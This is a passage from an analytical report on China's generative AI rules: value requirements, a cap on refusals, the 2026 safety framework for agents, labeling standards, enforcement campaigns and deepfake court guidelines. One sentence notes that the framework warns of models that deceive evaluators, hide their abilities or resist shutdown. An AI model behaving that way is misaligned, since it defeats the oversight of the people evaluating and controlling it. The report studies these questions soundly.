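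Vague rules encourage companies to block too much. The cap on refusals is a serious attempt to counter this, because a model that refuses too often fails the test. Few content rules anywhere penalize a company for withholding lawful information. However, the cap doesn't count evasive answers. The standard requires companies to make answers more accurate and useful, but it sets no pass mark for this. The rules can also make users cautious. Under the 2024 document, a company had to take measures such as suspending the service for anyone who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company choose the number, as long as it announces the rule to users.

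The suppression of true statements is a more basic problem that better drafting would not fix. Only one of the eight political risks, false and harmful information, requires a statement to be untrue. An accurate account of an official's crimes could harm the national image, and the standard makes no exception for true statements. A separate clause covers accuracy, but it defines accuracy as agreement with common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", which would not protect a true claim that most people in China have never heard.

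Defenders of the rules appeal to the public interest. Zou Xuegeng, a legal scholar, argued in the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily* that criminals' use of face-swapping and voice cloning had shaken people's trust in what they see. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, as translated by Cowhig (2026), presents the Provisions and the Interim Measures as giving equal weight to development and security. The concern about trust is a good argument for labels and for a ban on impersonation. A defender could extend it to incitement, since accurate reports of real crimes can stir up ethnic violence, but it does not justify withholding the death toll of a famine that ended more than sixty years ago.

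The most general objection is that a state should not decide which values AI systems express. CSET attributes the standards to the leadership's concern that AI tools will produce content the Party finds objectionable. One reply is that private developers also choose values. A company training a chatbot decides which answers count as good and which requests to refuse without a public vote, while a government can at least claim to act for the whole country.

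That reply is right that no chatbot is free of values. Without a state value requirement, however, developers can make different choices, and a user who dislikes one company's chatbot can try another. China's requirement applies to every generative AI service offered to the public in the country. It also lets the state set the standard for answers about its own conduct, so companies have most reason to avoid giving independent answers on the subjects where people most need them.

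### Agents and open-weight models

The rules of 2022 and 2023 dealt with systems that produce content. By 2026 many companies were offering agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, and the regulators turned to these in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework appeared on 14 September 2026, and TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). When the previous version came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote of the Party's "unwavering focus" on the risks of AI-generated content.

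The new framework's classification of agent risks covers the misuse of identities and permissions, errors in reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory, but not political values. For models in general, the framework warns of systems that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or resist being shut down, and one of its principles is that AI must always remain under human control.

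The text also mentions values in its preface and its section on data, but neither passage adds a value requirement for agents. The preface repeats 向上向善, the closing phrase of Article 4 of the Provisions, as part of the framework's philosophy. The section on data warns that false or biased training material can impair a model's "value alignment" (价值观对齐) and lead to illegal output.

The framework also could not create a legal duty, because it is only guidance. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview by the state broadcaster CCTV, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies. But the older Provisions and Interim Measures already cover many agents, because they apply whenever a company offers the Chinese public an agent that writes text or makes images.

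Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate. The framework notes that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that a developer cannot repair every copy. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of the full CCTV interview, also mentions red lines for downloading and using such models. But the value requirements in the Provisions and the Interim Measures apply only when someone offers a service, so no provider has to review the answer if a person downloads a model, retrains it to answer the famine question and runs it at home.

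## Labels and enforcement, 2023 to 2026

In spring 2023, internet police in a county in Gansu, in northwestern China, found an online article claiming that a local train accident had killed nine people. There had been no such accident. According to Zheng's *ChatGPT*, a report for the South China Morning Post, more than 20 accounts on Baijiahao, a blogging platform run by the search company Baidu, had posted the article at the same time, and it had drawn over 15,000 clicks. The police traced it to a company owned by a man surnamed Hong. About ten days later they searched his home and computer and detained him, saying he had used AI to "concoct false and untrue information".

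The police detained Hong on suspicion of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broadly worded offense in the Criminal Law that normally carries up to five years in prison. Article 6 of the Provisions bans fake news, but the Provisions give the police no power to detain anyone, because Article 22 leaves punishment to other legislation. Fortune (2023) was therefore only loosely correct in calling the case one of the first enforcement actions under China's new deepfake rules. Zheng described it more cautiously, as the first such detention to become public after the Provisions took effect.

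The labeling rules of the time could hardly have stopped the story. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so regulators had little power over the company, and text pasted into a blog carries no technical mark. Article 17 also required the company whose service makes the content to label it, not the person who posts it.

### The Labeling Measures

The Labeling Measures extended these duties to users and to the platforms that carry their posts. The CAC issued the Measures in March 2025 with the broadcasting regulator and the two ministries that had co-issued the Provisions. They took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025.

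In an official question-and-answer text, the Cyberspace Administration of China said that AI tools had made false information spread faster and that labels would help people recognize it. The labels were meant to show which content AI had generated, who had generated it and where it came from. Officials left hidden labels in text and digital watermarks in images, audio and video optional because these were technically difficult or might be expensive.

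Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires visible labels from services that fall under the first paragraph of Article 17 of the Provisions, so the old condition about misleading the public still applies. But the standard's list of typical cases now names image, music and video generators, which makes it harder for their makers to claim an exemption.

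The technical details are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). A written label must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, and "generated" or "synthesized".

| Content | Form of the visible label | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small corner mark containing "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in between |
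| Image | Words at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side | An edge or corner |
| Audio | A spoken notice at normal speed, or a rhythm of short-long, short-short | Start, end or a suitable point in between |
| Video | Words at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side, shown for at least two seconds | An edge or corner of the opening picture, and optionally again later |

The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI", which few listeners will recognize without being told. A chatbot can instead keep a notice on the screen, near the answer, at the top or bottom of the window, or in the background. If users can download, copy or export the output, the resulting file must contain a visible label.

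The hidden label goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the content. The standard prescribes a single record, marked "AIGC", which holds:

- a code for whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated
- the name or code of the company that generated it, and that company's number for the item
- the name or code of the platform that published it, and the platform's own number
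- two reserved fields, which companies can use for a digital signature to reveal tampering

The record does not include the user's name. However, a provider with proper logs could match the item's number to an account, and the identity checks in Article 9 of the Provisions link the account to a person.

### One video from generation to upload

Suppose a video generator produces a ten-second clip of a flooded street, 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 tall. The provider must put text at least 54 pixels tall, such as "AI生成" ("AI-generated"), at an edge or corner of the opening picture and keep it there for two seconds. The provider also writes the metadata record, using code 1 for AI-generated content. Until a platform publishes the clip, the record's platform fields repeat the provider's details.

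The customer then uploads the clip to a short-video platform. The platform must check the metadata and, if it finds code 1, place a prominent notice beside the video telling viewers that it is AI-generated. It also adds its own name and number to the record. If someone reposts the file on another platform, that platform presumably replaces the first platform's name and number with its own, since a file may hold only one record, but the generator's details remain.

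A customer who films the screen instead of uploading the original creates a new file without the record. The platform then has to rely on other evidence:

| Evidence | Notice to viewers | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata identifies the content as AI-generated | AI-generated | 1 |
| No hidden label, but the user declares it | Possibly AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces | Suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

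Article 10 requires the customer to declare the clip. If the customer does not declare it and cuts the first two seconds, identifying it depends on the platform's detection software, and the Measures set no accuracy standard for that software. If the software misses the clip, viewers see what appears to be an ordinary video of a flood.

A customer can also legally get a copy without the visible label. Under Article 9, the provider may supply one if its user agreement makes clear that the customer is responsible for labeling, and it must keep records of the recipient for at least six months. The exception helps a film studio that doesn't want a caption across its footage. It covers only the visible label, so the metadata should still identify the clip.

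Article 10 bans maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and supplying tools for doing so. Article 18 of the Provisions did not mention forgery or tools. Forgery matters because someone could discredit a genuine recording by adding an AI label. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a similar case that involved no label, in which a man in Jiangsu province falsely claimed that a company had used AI to make its video of a car drifting.

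### How well labels survive

Audits outside China have found many cases where viewers don't see what a file's metadata records. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that major platforms were failing to label AI content, partly because some read the metadata without showing it to users. Indicator published another audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, in March 2026. A reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the labeling was still inconsistent. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, reported in its summary, *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI's models, but that platforms tended to miss metadata written by other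 companies' tools.

Those platforms had made voluntary promises, so the audits do not measure compliance with the Labeling Measures. China's compulsory format should reduce one of the problems, because every platform has to look for the same record, but it does not help when a file has lost its metadata.

Huanqiu's *网店3个月内遭遇9起AI造假退款!强制标识背后的两难困局* describes an autumn 2025 case involving a family that sells citrus fruit online from Jiaxing, near Shanghai. Buyers demanded nine refunds in three months, with photos of rotten or shriveled fruit. The owner's daughter noticed what looked like the remains of a cropped watermark in the corner of one photo. The sales platform rejected her appeal for lack of evidence and said it could not determine whether AI had made the pictures. The orders totaled less than 1,000 yuan, too little for a criminal fraud case. No one established whether the photos were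 fake, and the family had no practical way to find out.

### The campaigns of 2026

The CAC had already acted against AI products before labels became compulsory, in a campaign that began in April 2025 (The Star, *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025). In February 2026, regulators announced a crackdown on unlabeled AI posts on Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls it the first major enforcement action disclosed since the Labeling Measures took effect. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) gives the figures.

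That action dealt with people who posted unlabeled content. On 28 April the CAC turned to a company that makes the tools, naming three ByteDance products: Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and chatting with virtual characters; and Jimeng, a website for generating images and video. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the failures, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible. It mentions no fine and does not specify which labels were missing. The CAC did not cite the Provisions, although both labels come from Articles 16 and 17.

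ByteDance evidently has the technology to label. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labeling under European Union law, researchers generated an image and a video with CapCut in September, and both files carried origin metadata and a visible mark before upload. These two files came from the international app months after the warning, so they don't establish what Jianying was doing in April, but they suggest that the obstacle there was not technical.

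Two days after the warning, the CAC opened a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists missing model filings, unsafe training data and weak labeling among the targets of the campaign's first phase. The second phase dealt with what people made and posted.

| Announced in 2026 | Subject | Items removed | Accounts acted against | AI products, sites or apps acted against |
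|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Unlabeled AI content | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | Not given |
| 6 July | Campaign, first phase | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 |
| 2 September | Campaign, second phase | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 |
| 6 November | AI impersonation of public figures | Over 47,000 | 3,961 | Not given |

The September figures can't be totals for the whole campaign, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had already reported more removed items and more products in July. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) nevertheless presents them as totals. The two phases together come to over 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts, if the CAC counted none twice.

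In July the CAC also reported that over 1,300 AI-related goods had been removed from sale and nine open-source datasets had been removed. Huawei had begun checking filings and labels separately in its app store, so companies that can block apps took on some of the campaign's work.

### What the published cases were about

The Cyberspace Administration of China published seven groups of cases in September, with the account names partly hidden. In the impersonation cases, people had used face-swapping and voice cloning to show public figures dancing suggestively, embracing or kissing. In November the agency added cases of accounts that used celebrities' cloned faces and voices to sell goods, and of others that spread a rumor that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. Most of the people behind these cases wanted followers or sales.

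False information included invented disaster and rescue scenes. In August the police published 14 cases of rumors about businesses, several involving AI. In one, two men had made fake videos of car crashes. Most offenders received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges, according to Xinhua. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* describes AI-written stories that the internet authority singled out, including false reports that Guangzhou had banned food delivery and that a fruit vendor had been fined 1.4 million yuan for lacking a license. Such stories touch on politics because they attribute absurd or harsh decisions to local officials.

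The sexual and violent material ranged from mass-produced horror images to AI agents with pornographic profile pictures and conversations. Cases of harm to minors involved generated images of pregnant or fighting children and disturbing cartoons aimed at young viewers. A visible label would not have made any of this material acceptable. The CAC said that operators who refused to correct such faults could face warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

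The clearest political cases concern the armed forces. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reports penalties in June for an invented story about a pregnant woman whose husband had died on a military mission, for videos of people in uniform threatening to shoot, and for mockery of public figures connected with the military. The regulator complained that the accounts had misled the public and also that they had damaged the military's image, which is not a complaint about deception.

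Values also mattered in less political cases. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the campaign's initial targets included "digital swill", low-grade AI content with muddled logic and "harmful values". The September cases include accounts that rewrote the classic novels *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West* with altered characters and lurid plots. Few viewers would mistake these videos for the originals. The CAC objected to how the videos changed the classics, an objection much closer to the "value orientation" in Article 4 of the Provisions than to the labeling rules.

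None of the cases in the September and November notices involves criticism of the Party or a chatbot's answer to a political question. Companies may block most such material before anyone sees it, or the CAC may prefer not to publicize it. Officials chose these cases as warnings, so the selection is a poor guide to how common each kind of offense is.

The totals have other weaknesses. The CAC did not break down the campaign's figures by type of content, so it is unclear how many items lacked only a label or how many were political. The Chinese word for action against an account, 处置, can cover anything from a restriction to a permanent ban. According to the notices, the accounts were also dealt with under both the law and their agreements with the platforms, so some may have broken only a platform's rules.

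The totals also do not show whether AI misuse fell. People in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, fourteen times as many as the year before, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). More removals could reflect more violations, better detection or more pressure on platforms. Judging the campaign would require knowing how much unlawful content the platforms missed and how much lawful content they removed by mistake, but the CAC gave neither figure.

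### Higher fines and private lawsuits

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendments raised the maximum fine for a company that fails to stop the spread of prohibited content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan, which applies in cases with especially serious consequences. They did not create a separate fine for a missing AI label. A platform therefore risks far more by leaving prohibited content online than a video editor does by omitting a label, and it has good reason to remove doubtful posts instead of labeling them.

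Fines do not compensate the person whose face or voice was copied. *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (Liu, 2026) summarizes the guidelines that the Supreme People's Court issued for such disputes on 7 September 2026. Under the guidelines, making or distributing a recognizable digital replica of someone without consent infringes that person's rights. This somewhat strengthens the consent rule in Article 14 of the Provisions, which only requires an app to prompt its customers to ask for consent. The Beijing Internet Court had already ruled in April 2024 that an AI copy of an identifiable voice could infringe the speaker's rights.

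The guidelines also cover false statements that a model produces by itself. A provider can be liable if it fails to act in time after someone notifies it that its system has generated content infringing a person's rights. Users can be liable if they deliberately induce a system to produce such content. The victim can ask the court for an injunction if waiting for a judgment could cause serious harm that would be hard to repair, as with a fake sexual video.
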